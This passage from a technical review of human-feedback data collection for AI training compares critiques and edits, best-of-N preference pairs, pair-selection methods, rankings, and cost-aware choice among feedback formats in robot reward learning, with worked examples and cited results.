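| Original model | Original model | 84.6 |
| Trained on human critiques | Original model | 85.4 |
| None | Trained on human edits | 84.5 |
| Trained on human critiques | Trained on human edits | 87.0 |

Only the combination of a trained critic and a trained editor clearly raised the score. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, though, so the differences are uncertain. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the editor scored 67.4 without critiques, compared with 62.8 for the full system. Detailed criticism seems useful mainly when the question is hard enough for the first answer to have real faults.

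The *HelpSteer3* editor also had a problem that could affect any SFT on edits. After being trained on edits as demonstrations, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique pointed out clear faults. Human editors had kept most of the original text, so copying it predicted most tokens correctly. *HelpSteer3* fixed this by also using edits as comparisons. It trained a reward model on 3,274 good edits, each paired with a bad edit and with the unchanged answer, and then used reinforcement learning.

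A team can also use the trained critic and editor to produce new demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used them to improve answers to about 22,000 prompts. SFT on the improved answers raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8. Most of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model, since the model that wrote the first drafts already scored 85.0. Training that stronger model on the improved answers raised its score by only 3.4 points.

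### What critiques and edits cost

Few of these studies report how long a critique or an edit takes. The best evidence is still from CH-Wang and colleagues, who found that marking passages and giving reasons added 9% to the time for a comparison. At that rate, collecting reasons would save time overall if it reduced the number of comparisons needed by a little over 8%. Wojtowicz and colleagues paid $3.75 for a session of 20 choices, or about 19 cents per choice. Sessions took a median of 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, including practice and final questions, but the researchers don't report separate times for the people who also made corrections.

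A full critique probably costs much more than a short reason. In *HelpSteer3*, the average critique had 438 characters, or roughly 75 words, and annotators sometimes had to check facts or run code. Three to five people wrote critiques of each answer, and the researchers kept the three that agreed most, so each edit required at least three critiques first. Editors who ignored the critiques tended to shorten answers, perhaps because deleting text is quicker than writing it, so some edits had to be redone.

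The results of Ye and colleagues suggest roughly what critiques could be worth. When 5,000 comparisons with critiques match 90,000 without, a comparison with a critique is better value if it costs less than 18 times as much as an ordinary one. Near 200,000 comparisons, critiques add almost nothing, so they would have to be nearly free to be worth buying. The value of human critiques may change differently as the dataset grows, but a price that makes sense for the first few thousand could still be far too high later.

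Edits are most useful on answers of middling quality. *HelpSteer3* excluded answers that most annotators found perfect, which left nothing to improve, and those that most found unhelpful, which needed a complete rewrite. Writing a new demonstration may take no longer than editing an unhelpful answer, and the result doesn't inherit the draft's structure. As models improve, there will also be fewer ordinary prompts where an edit adds much.

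Edits from users can cost the developer almost nothing, because people correct drafts they need for their own use. The amount of data then depends on how many people use the product, and the developer can't choose the prompts. Misra and colleagues treat an unedited draft as having an edit cost of zero. In a real log, however, some unedited drafts will come from satisfied users and others from users who gave up and wrote their own.

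## How many candidates to put behind each comparison

A team can make a comparison more informative by asking the annotator for a critique or an edit, or by changing which two answers the annotator sees. The usual method for changing the answers is *best-of-N* sampling. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and a person or a judging model picks the best as the chosen answer. The rejected answer is either the worst of the rest or a random one. With $N = 2$ this is an ordinary comparison. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the best and worst of several candidates as DPO data for LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model.

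*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how the best $N$ depends on the number of labels, counting each finished pair as one label.

### From two candidates to eight

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer to the question about stale bread, each a quarter of the time. One kind is wrong, one is vague, one is correct, and one is complete, meaning it is correct and also explains where to keep the loaf. The table shows each combination's share of the training pairs, leaving out pairs in which both answers are the same kind.

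| Pair | N = 2 | N = 8, random rejected | N = 8, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and wrong | 16.7% | 30.3% | 80.4% |
| Complete and vague | 16.7% | 30.3% | 9.2% |
| Complete and correct | 16.7% | 30.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct and wrong | 16.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Correct and vague | 16.7% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Vague and wrong | 16.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

With eight candidates, the best one is usually complete, so most pairs compare a complete answer with something else. Only about 3 of 1,000 labels compare a vague answer with a wrong one, down from 167 with two candidates.

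### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues mainly analyse a simpler version, in which the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the model and can occasionally be better than the chosen one. With unlimited pairs of this kind, a reward model learns the scores

$$r_N(y) = \log\frac{u_y^N - v_y^N}{p_y} + c.$$

For a given prompt, $p_y$ is the chance that the model writes answer $y$, $u_y$ is the share of its answers that are no better than $y$, and $v_y$ is the share that are strictly worse. The numerator is the chance that $y$ is the best of $N$, and $c$ is a constant for each prompt. These scores put the answers in their true order. The *margin* between two answers is the difference between their scores, which works out as

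$$r_N(y) - r_N(y') = N\log\frac{u_y}{u_{y'}} + B_N,$$

where $B_N$ stays bounded as $N$ grows. The margin is therefore roughly proportional to $N$. Between a complete and a correct answer about bread, it is 0.34 with two candidates and 2.24 with eight. A reward model that underestimates the difference by one point would put the two answers in the wrong order in the first case but not in the second.

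*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn, $\Delta_f$ is the score difference that $f$ gives a pair, $P$ is the distribution of training pairs and $Q$ is the distribution of test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of $f$ and $g$. The ratio is close to zero when two reward functions disagree on the test pairs but nearly agree on the training pairs, because the training labels then provide little evidence about which function is right.

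If the test covers all six combinations in the bread example equally, and the model can learn any scores, connectivity is 1 with two candidates. With eight candidates, connectivity drops to 0.53 if the rejected answer is random and 0.15 if it is the worst. Pukdee and colleagues write that connectivity shrinks on an exponential scale as $N$ grows, but their upper bound also contains a term that doesn't depend on $N$. In the bread example, connectivity levels off at 0.5 when the rejected answer is random, because every kind of answer is still compared with the complete one. It falls towards zero when the rejected answer is the worst.

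Margin and connectivity come together in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. With high probability,

$$\text{Acc} \ge \Pr_Q\Big(h \ge k + \frac{M}{N}\Big) - \frac{D\,C(n)}{\lambda\,k^2 N^2} \qquad \text{for every } k > 0.$$

Here $h = |\log(u_y/u_{y'})|$ measures how far apart the two answers in a test pair are. The first term is the share of test pairs whose answers are far enough apart to be easy, where the cutoff $k$ sets how far. The bound is tightest at the $k$ that gives the highest value. $M/N$ is a correction that shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term subtracts pairs the model may get wrong because it learned from only $n$ labels. $C(n)$ is larger for more flexible models and falls as labels accumulate, while $D$ is a constant. The $N^2$ represents the benefit of wider margins, so going from two candidates to eight would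 divide the second term by 16 if nothing else changed. Lower connectivity makes the term larger again.

The second term matters most when labels are few, which is when wider margins can help most. With enough labels, the second term vanishes for every $N$, and the first term is at least as large for a larger $N$ as for a smaller one. The bound therefore doesn't predict that a small $N$ will win once labels are plentiful, and evidence for such a reversal has to come from experiments.

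### A reversal on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues first used 16 artificial items, each serving as both a prompt and an answer, with a small neural network as the true reward. Larger values of $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few labels. With 8,192 or more labels, $N = 2$ matched or beat them, and at 131,072 labels it led $N = 8$ by as much as 10 percentage points. One likely reason is that with a large $N$, poor answers are mostly compared with the best one and lose, which gives little information about which poor answer is worse.

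This is a true crossover, but it occurs at a level of coverage that no preference dataset for a language model comes close to. Sixteen prompts with 16 possible answers each allow only 1,920 different comparisons, so 8,192 labels are enough to cover each comparison more than four times, and 131,072 are enough to cover each one 68 times.

In a test on real prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions, and an existing reward model picked the best. Larger values of $N$ again did better with few labels, and their advantage shrank with more labels but did not reverse. With $N = 16$, 2,048 labels gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with $N = 2$, but required 32,768 generated answers instead of 16,384. Rejecting the worst answer worked better than rejecting a random one when labels were few, but the two methods worked about equally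 well when there were many.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible answers. A team with cheap machine labels still has a reason to choose a small $N$, since it can use the saved computation for more pairs.

The mix of candidates also matters. The margin between two answers widens when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. In a test with 512 labels and $N = 4$, accuracy on safety comparisons improved when the pool contained more low-scoring answers and dropped substantially when it contained more high-scoring ones. The important distinction for safety is between harmful and acceptable answers, and few answers in a mostly excellent pool fall between those two in quality.

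### What it costs to find the best of N

These label counts assume that finding the best answer takes no extra work. A knockout tournament finds the best of 16 answers in 15 comparisons, with 8, 4, 2 and 1 in its four rounds. No method can guarantee fewer, because each comparison eliminates only one answer. Pukdee and colleagues say that a person could find the best answer with at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ comparisons, which is 4 for 16 answers, but that is the number of rounds.

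If each label took 15 comparisons, the 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ would require 30,720 comparisons, almost four times the 8,192 needed to reach the same accuracy with $N = 2$. A team that collected all 15 could also train on all of them instead of keeping one pair.

Having annotators read all 16 answers once and pick a winner may not save time when the answers are long. In the work of CH-Wang and colleagues, comparing two long answers took 419 seconds. If reading accounts for most of that, choosing among 16 would take about 56 minutes. Making 2,048 such choices would then take about 1,900 hours, twice as long as 8,192 ordinary comparisons. Images are quicker to look through, so a large $N$ is more practical for them. For long text, a large $N$ saves human work only if a machine narrows down the candidates first.

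### Choosing the pair before paying for the label

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses the model being trained to choose which pair to annotate. The log ratio in the DPO loss gives every answer an implied score, and the difference between two answers' scores predicts the gap between them without any annotation. Eight answers to a prompt form 28 pairs, but the annotator labels only the selected one, so each prompt needs one comparison however many answers the model writes.

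The experiment started with a Llama 3 8B model already trained on 10,000 examples and used another reward model as the annotator. Pairs with the smallest predicted gap gave better results than random pairs, and pairs with the largest gap gave worse results. The model was already right about the winner in 63% of the pairs where it predicted a large gap, compared with 55% where it predicted the smallest gaps, so it had less to learn from the large-gap labels.

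Yang and colleagues also split 30,000 prompts across three rounds of labelling and training. The table shows how often the final model's answers beat GPT-4's.

| Prompts in each round | Judged by the reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |

The paper recommends spending more in the early rounds, since a better early model produces better answers to label in later rounds. The two judges disagree about whether this beats an even split, and the differences are small. The results mainly suggest not saving most of the budget for the end.

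In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about gaps. They collected answers from 30 models for each prompt and chose pairs in several ways, with a language model as the annotator. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on four benchmarks after DPO, and on RewardBench 2 for a separately trained reward model.

| How they chose the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
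|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps beat 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually, and random pairs worked fairly well for them, probably because reward models benefit from variety. The method in the last row needed no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It was the best choice for DPO but by far the worst for a reward model, and it also did much worse with two other preference losses.

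### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears because the two studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues used the gap implied by the model in training, which shows what that model has already learned. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model's estimate of the difference in quality. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two by subtracting the size of the first gap from the size of the second:

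$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the score implied by the model in training. If a pair's scores differ by 3 under the reward model and by 2.8 under the model in training, the model has little left to learn from the pair. If they differ by only 0.3 under the model in training, the pair is valuable. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of an existing dataset, this measure selected better data than either gap alone.

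The pools of answers also differed. Thirty models of very different strength produce some pairs with large real differences, while eight answers from one model are more alike. The budget may also matter. Yang and colleagues note that Muldrew and colleagues had favoured large gaps when training a base model with very few labels, whereas the model in Yang and colleagues' study had already learned from 10,000. A team might therefore do best with large gaps at first and small ones later, but neither study tested that sequence.

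Some disagreement remains, since *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair with a small gap on either measure, including the implied one. Close pairs also pose a practical problem that none of these experiments could detect, because machines supplied their labels. If two answers differ by 0.2 points in true quality, the Bradley-Terry model implies that people will prefer the worse one 45% of the time. Close pairs probably also take people longer to judge, but Yang and colleagues counted every pair as equally expensive.

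Very large gaps can also make results worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained on the best and worst. Results mostly stopped improving or got worse. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, using answers about two standard deviations above and below the average score gave a win rate of 48.2%, roughly three points higher than using the best and worst. Using two good answers, one and two standard deviations above average, gave only 34.6%. They recommend using the best of all the answers as the preferred one and the worst of a random five as the rejected one.

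The benefit of a large gap may come mostly from the better answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen answer largely determines the result and that the rejected answer matters less. But a good chosen answer isn't enough by itself, since Melikidze and colleagues got worse results than random pairing when they paired two answers that were both likely to be excellent.

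Close pairs make more sense when the goal is to rank a fixed set of answers. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* simulated 100 items with known scores. A Swiss tournament, which uses earlier results to pair items whose outcome is hard to predict, worked best on small and medium budgets. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Comparing every item with every other clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons, or about three full rounds of all 4,950 pairs. The better way to choose pairs did change with the budget in this simulation, although it involved no human annotators and trained no language model.

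### Ranking several answers at once

An annotator can also put three or more answers in order. The standard model for this, *Plackett-Luce*, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

With $K = 2$, the ranking model is the Bradley-Terry model. Instead of training on the whole ranking, a developer can split it into pairs and train on those. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons.

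*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings contain more information than pairs but demand more of annotators. Sorting four answers can take five comparisons, so the six pairs a ranking yields take much more work than a single pair. Ranking mainly saves reading, because the annotator reads four answers once instead of reading ten across five separate comparisons.

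*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested rankings on three simulated robot tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked pictures of the robot by how close it was to finishing the task. Every method in the table had 728 requests for feedback, and the figures are average success rates over five runs.

| Feedback | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
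|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

No ranking size was best on every task, and standard errors ranged from 4 to 22 points. After correcting for the number of tests, Katkuri and colleagues found that keeping the rankings whole was not significantly better than splitting them. When they cut the requests to 182 on the drawer task, the success rate with rankings of three fell from 74% to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

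Giving both methods the same number of requests also favoured rankings, because a ranking of four showed the judge twice as many pictures as a pair. A person would take longer to rank four pictures than to compare two, so this experiment gives a team paying by the hour little reason to replace pairs with rankings.

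## Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for next

A team that fixes its mix of feedback in advance has to guess when comparisons will become more useful than demonstrations. It could instead choose after every answer, by working out which question would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar. Researchers have mostly developed this approach for robots, which often learn from one person who will answer only a few dozen questions.

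### Information gain per unit of cost

The method starts with a set of candidate rewards and a belief $b$, which gives each candidate a probability. Entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_r b(r)\log_2 b(r)$, measures the uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. The *information gain* of a question $q$ is the expected fall in entropy from asking it:

$$IG(q) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(b \mid c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2\frac{p(c\mid r,q)}{\sum_{r'} b(r')\,p(c\mid r',q)}\right],$$

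where $c$ is the person's answer. The method asks the question with the highest $IG(q)/\text{cost}(q)$, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and repeats.

Suppose a delivery robot can take 100 routes to a door. The table shows what three of them are worth under four equally likely candidate rewards. The other 97 are worth nothing under all four. The robot can ask only for a demonstration or for a comparison of the hall and garden routes.

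| Candidate | Hall | Garden | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A person who always chooses the best route would demonstrate the hall under A, the garden under B, and the road under C or D. Half the time the demonstration identifies the reward, which gains 2 bits. The other half of the time it leaves C and D, which gains 1 bit. The information gain of a demonstration is therefore 1.5 bits. A comparison of the hall with the garden separates A and C from B and D, so it always gains 1 bit. If a comparison costs one unit, the bits per unit of cost are:

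| Price of a demonstration | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the robot asks for a demonstration and the person takes the road. A second demonstration would show the same route and provide no new information, while the comparison would still provide 1 bit and remove the remaining uncertainty. The best format has changed after one answer, for the same reason that demonstrations stopped narrowing the feasible region in the six-cell grid.

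The rule is *greedy*, meaning that it considers only the next question, which can waste money. When a demonstration costs 2 and a comparison costs 1, the robot asks for the comparison first. That always leaves two candidates, and repeating the same comparison cannot separate them, so the robot also has to buy the demonstration, for a total of 3. If it started with the demonstration, it would need the comparison only half the time, for an average of 2.5. Finding the best full sequence of questions is generally too hard to compute, so nearly all the methods below are greedy.

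### One model for every format

To compare formats, the method needs the probability of each possible answer under each reward. The noisy-choice model of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplies it:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

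Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, the *grounding* $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, and $\beta$ is the person's reliability, which Larian and colleagues took to be infinite. Formats differ only in their options and grounding:

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
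| Switching the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might give | Any trajectory that obeys it, all equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The options in a comparison are known because the robot presents them, but learning from a demonstration requires an assumption about what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong reward.

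The delivery example shows how much this matters. The next table applies the formula to the first question, using the same $\beta$ for both formats.

| $\beta$ | Demonstration is the best route | Comparison is right | Demonstration, bits | Comparison, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 34% | 88% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 77% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 1.44 | 0.94 |

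An unreliable person can still pick the better of two routes most of the time. But when the same person has to demonstrate one of 100 routes, they usually choose a poor one because there are so many. At equal prices, comparisons are therefore better when $\beta$ is 1 or 2, and demonstrations are better when it is 3 or 5. If the robot could take only the three routes that matter, a demonstration would gain 0.38 bits at $\beta = 1$ and would beat the comparison.

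*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of reversal in experiments. Comparisons became more informative than demonstrations when the person acted very suboptimally, even with the same $\beta$ for both. Reliability causes this reversal, so it can occur at any budget.

Ghosal and colleagues also point out that earlier work often used one fixed $\beta$ for every kind of feedback. In the delivery example, a robot that assumed a $\beta$ of 5 would expect 1.44 bits from a demonstration. If the true value were 1, the demonstration would contain only 0.04 bits, and the robot would draw much stronger conclusions than the demonstration supports.

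### Does the switch happen in practice?

Jeon and colleagues tested switching between formats in eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on each cell's red, green and blue values. The robot could ask about ten start-goal pairs in each grid. In each of ten rounds, it asked for a demonstration, a comparison, or whichever looked better. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

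Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly at first, but additional ones helped little. Comparisons were slower but eventually gave more information. The robot that could use both began with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. It ended with less uncertainty and smaller losses in the test grids than with demonstrations alone, and it reached that result in fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

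This is a true reversal within ten questions, whereas Larian and colleagues found none within 20, probably because they drew their comparisons at random. In the six-cell grid, comparisons that each halved the remaining region would leave 3.1% of the disc after five questions, less than the 5.1% left by the best demonstration. With random comparisons, the estimated crossover was 19 questions. Choosing questions well can therefore lower the crossover.

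The experiment didn't test the noisy-choice model. The simulated person never made mistakes, and comparisons and demonstrations cost the same. The robot chose questions by how many candidate rewards would remain, not by information gain. It judged a comparison by its worst possible answer but a demonstration by its average result, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage unless some pair splits the remaining rewards about evenly.

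If people can choose the feedback format, their choice is also informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot heading for lava. A person who could have corrected its path but switched it off instead probably thought every available correction was bad. In simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more, but it learned a worse reward if the person had picked the format at random.

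### Demonstrations first, then questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, a method that always uses demonstrations before comparisons. A few demonstrations set the initial belief about the reward function. The person then compares trajectories, with each comparison chosen by information gain.

They prove that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. The total information about the reward weights $\omega$ from demonstrations $D$ and answers $a$ splits into two parts:

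$$I(\omega; D, a) = I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; a \mid D).$$

If the robot cannot influence a demonstration, the information from the demonstration alone is the same whenever it arrives. But comparisons chosen afterward can focus on what the demonstration left uncertain, so they add more information. This argument is sound for a single comparison. For several, it also requires that choosing the best comparison at each step produces the best sequence, and the same paper says no theory guarantees this for information gain. The theorem doesn't establish whether a demonstration is worth the annotation budget it uses, and it doesn't apply if the robot can choose where a demonstration starts.

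In simulations of four tasks, the predicted order was consistently but only slightly better. Bıyık and colleagues used one demonstration and 15 comparisons because more demonstrations made the difference very small.

Having at least one demonstration mattered much more. Experiments on three tasks started with zero, one or three demonstrations and then added comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons it took to match the accuracy reached with one demonstration and ten comparisons.

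| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

One demonstration was therefore worth 10 to 25 comparisons. However, the paper also says each simulated user answered only 25 comparisons, so the two larger figures may be extrapolations.

Adding more demonstrations had mixed results. In the driving task, three demonstrations were better than one only for about the first ten comparisons. For the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to quality, since good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. Several poor ones make the robot confident in the wrong reward, which comparisons then have to correct.

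They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation, the two plans had reached similar accuracy. Most participants thought the mixed plan produced the better robot and said they would use it again. But they didn't find it significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. Over 15 comparisons, that adds about 11 minutes of waiting, which a budget counted in labels doesn't include.

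### Questions that people can answer

An older way to choose comparisons, *volume removal*, looks for questions whose answer the robot can't predict. With noisy answers, it can fail completely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person two identical trajectories scores as well as any possible pair, because each answer is equally likely. Information gain avoids this, as another way of writing it shows:

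$$IG(q) = H(c\mid q,b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(c\mid\omega,q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted. For two identical trajectories, both terms equal 1 bit, so the question scores zero. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real arm, participants found questions chosen this way significantly easier to answer.

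Bıyık and colleagues subtract cost from the information gain instead of dividing by it. The robot then stops when no question is worth more than it costs, which a ratio alone cannot determine. Subtraction requires a price for information, and the two rules can disagree. In the delivery example, suppose that a demonstration costs 2 units, a comparison costs 1, and the team would pay 1 unit for 0.4 bits. The demonstration then scores $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$ bits and the comparison $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Subtraction picks the demonstration, which is the cheaper first step here, while the ratio picks the comparison.

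### More formats, with prices

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) let the robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory. In simulations with 20 questions, each counted equally regardless of format, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons. In a task that didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then for comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, it learned better than robots limited to one format and better than an earlier version of DemPref, which always began with three demonstrations.

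Choosing the kind of feedback at each step had the clearest advantage over a fixed plan when every question had to start from the same situation. In that case, a second demonstration mostly repeats the first, so a plan that always asks for three gains little from the last two.

Fitzgerald and colleagues then set prices of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. The robot asked for more of the cheap verdicts, early in one task and midway or throughout in others. The exact pattern may not mean much, because *INQUIRE* divides information gain by the logarithm of the price. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison but counts as only 1.3 times as expensive. Multiplying every price by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, would reduce that ratio to 1.1 and could change which question the robot asks. Dividing by the price itself avoids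 the problem. The simulated teacher was also perfect, which favours demonstrations and makes yes-or-no verdicts more dependable than a real person's.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add the chance that a person won't answer. Their robot learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It first picks situations where its predictions have been wrong, then selects the format $f$ with the highest value of

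$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability of getting an answer, $C(f)$ is the cost, $t$ is the current round and $n_f$ is the number of answers received in that format so far. The second term makes the robot try formats it has rarely used, and $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The paper calls $V_f$ the information gain and says the method maximises it, but $V_f$ is in the denominator, so a larger value lowers the score. As defined, $V_f$ measures how far the robot's model still is from the feedback after learning from it. The formula therefore favours formats that the model has fitted well, which are not necessarily the ones that teach it the most.

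In four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including Ghosal and colleagues' method for choosing formats. The best fixed order differed between tasks. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box around hazards, but after them in the vase task. The simulated feedback was always accurate, so this difference can't be due to noise.

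### Learning from four formats together

A robot that switches formats has to combine the answers. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, five-point ratings and emergency stops. Each format has its own formula for the probability of an answer, and training maximises

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{R\sim q}\big[\log p_m(\mathcal{D}_m\mid R)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big),$$

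plus a term that keeps the rewards consistent with the model's estimates of long-term value. $\mathcal{D}_m$ is the feedback in format $m$, $q$ the learned belief about the reward and $p$ the initial one. Nobody has to decide how many comparisons a demonstration should count for, because the probabilities determine it.

When each format had its own label budget, using all four formats gave the best or nearly the best results on four of six simulated tasks. But the combination had more labels in total, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with the same total budget for each approach, 64 labels on most tasks and 256 on the lunar lander. They used a search to choose how to split the labels between formats. The table shows the results for four of the tasks, where 100 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

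| Task | Best single format | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 62 (ratings) | 99 (demonstrations and ratings) | 62 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 70 (comparisons) | 88 (demonstrations and ratings) | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 (comparisons) | 76 (comparisons and ratings) | 46 |
| Lunar lander | 116 (demonstrations) | 101 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112 |

In the three grids, spreading a small budget over four formats was worse than using the best pair, and usually worse than using the best single format. Some margins of error exceeded ten points, and picking the best of several noisy scores makes the top choices look better than they are. On the other two tasks, nearly every choice scored close to 100. These results suggest that a method for choosing formats also needs to leave some out.

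In two grids, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the model had the wrong noise level for comparisons, ratings or stops. But when very noisy demonstrations were modelled as nearly perfect, performance fell to 38% of the original score in one grid and 50% in the other. An adaptive method that starts with demonstrations therefore depends most on the format whose reliability is most harmful to overestimate. *MAVRL* estimates the uncertainty in its rewards but doesn't yet use that estimate to choose the next question.

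### What would have to change for language models

The robots in these experiments mostly learn a few weights on features they can already measure. The quality of a chat answer can't be reduced to such a list, so a team would need another way to represent its uncertainty, such as training several reward models on different samples of the data and treating them as the candidates. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) does something similar for a simpler problem, finding the best of a few language models. It collects annotations where the models that might be best give dissimilar answers.

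Existing methods for larger problems mostly choose questions within one format. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several that select preference data for language models, using measures such as a reward model's uncertainty or the variety of the prompts. A team would have to extend these methods to weigh the value of a demonstration against that of a comparison.

Demonstrations are harder to score than comparisons because a person could write any text. A language model can assign a probability to a given text, but that probability depends on wording as well as substance. Suppose two candidate models rate content identically but differ in style by 0.05 bits per token. A 100-token demonstration would then favour one of them by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1, without providing any information about which content is better. A comparison yields at most 1 bit, so the method would keep choosing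 demonstrations unless it discounted style.

Demonstrations give a language model information about the reward, but they also solve the cold-start problem, so one could be worth buying even if the team already knew exactly what it wanted. The method would therefore have to predict how much each label improves the trained model, and checking that prediction requires training runs.

Annotators also work in batches, often through a vendor, so a team can't retrain and choose again after every label. It would have to select thousands of questions at once without picking many redundant ones. Anand and Saisubramanian's approach may be easier to adapt, since it scores feedback formats by what happened in earlier rounds, without predicting the value of every possible answer.

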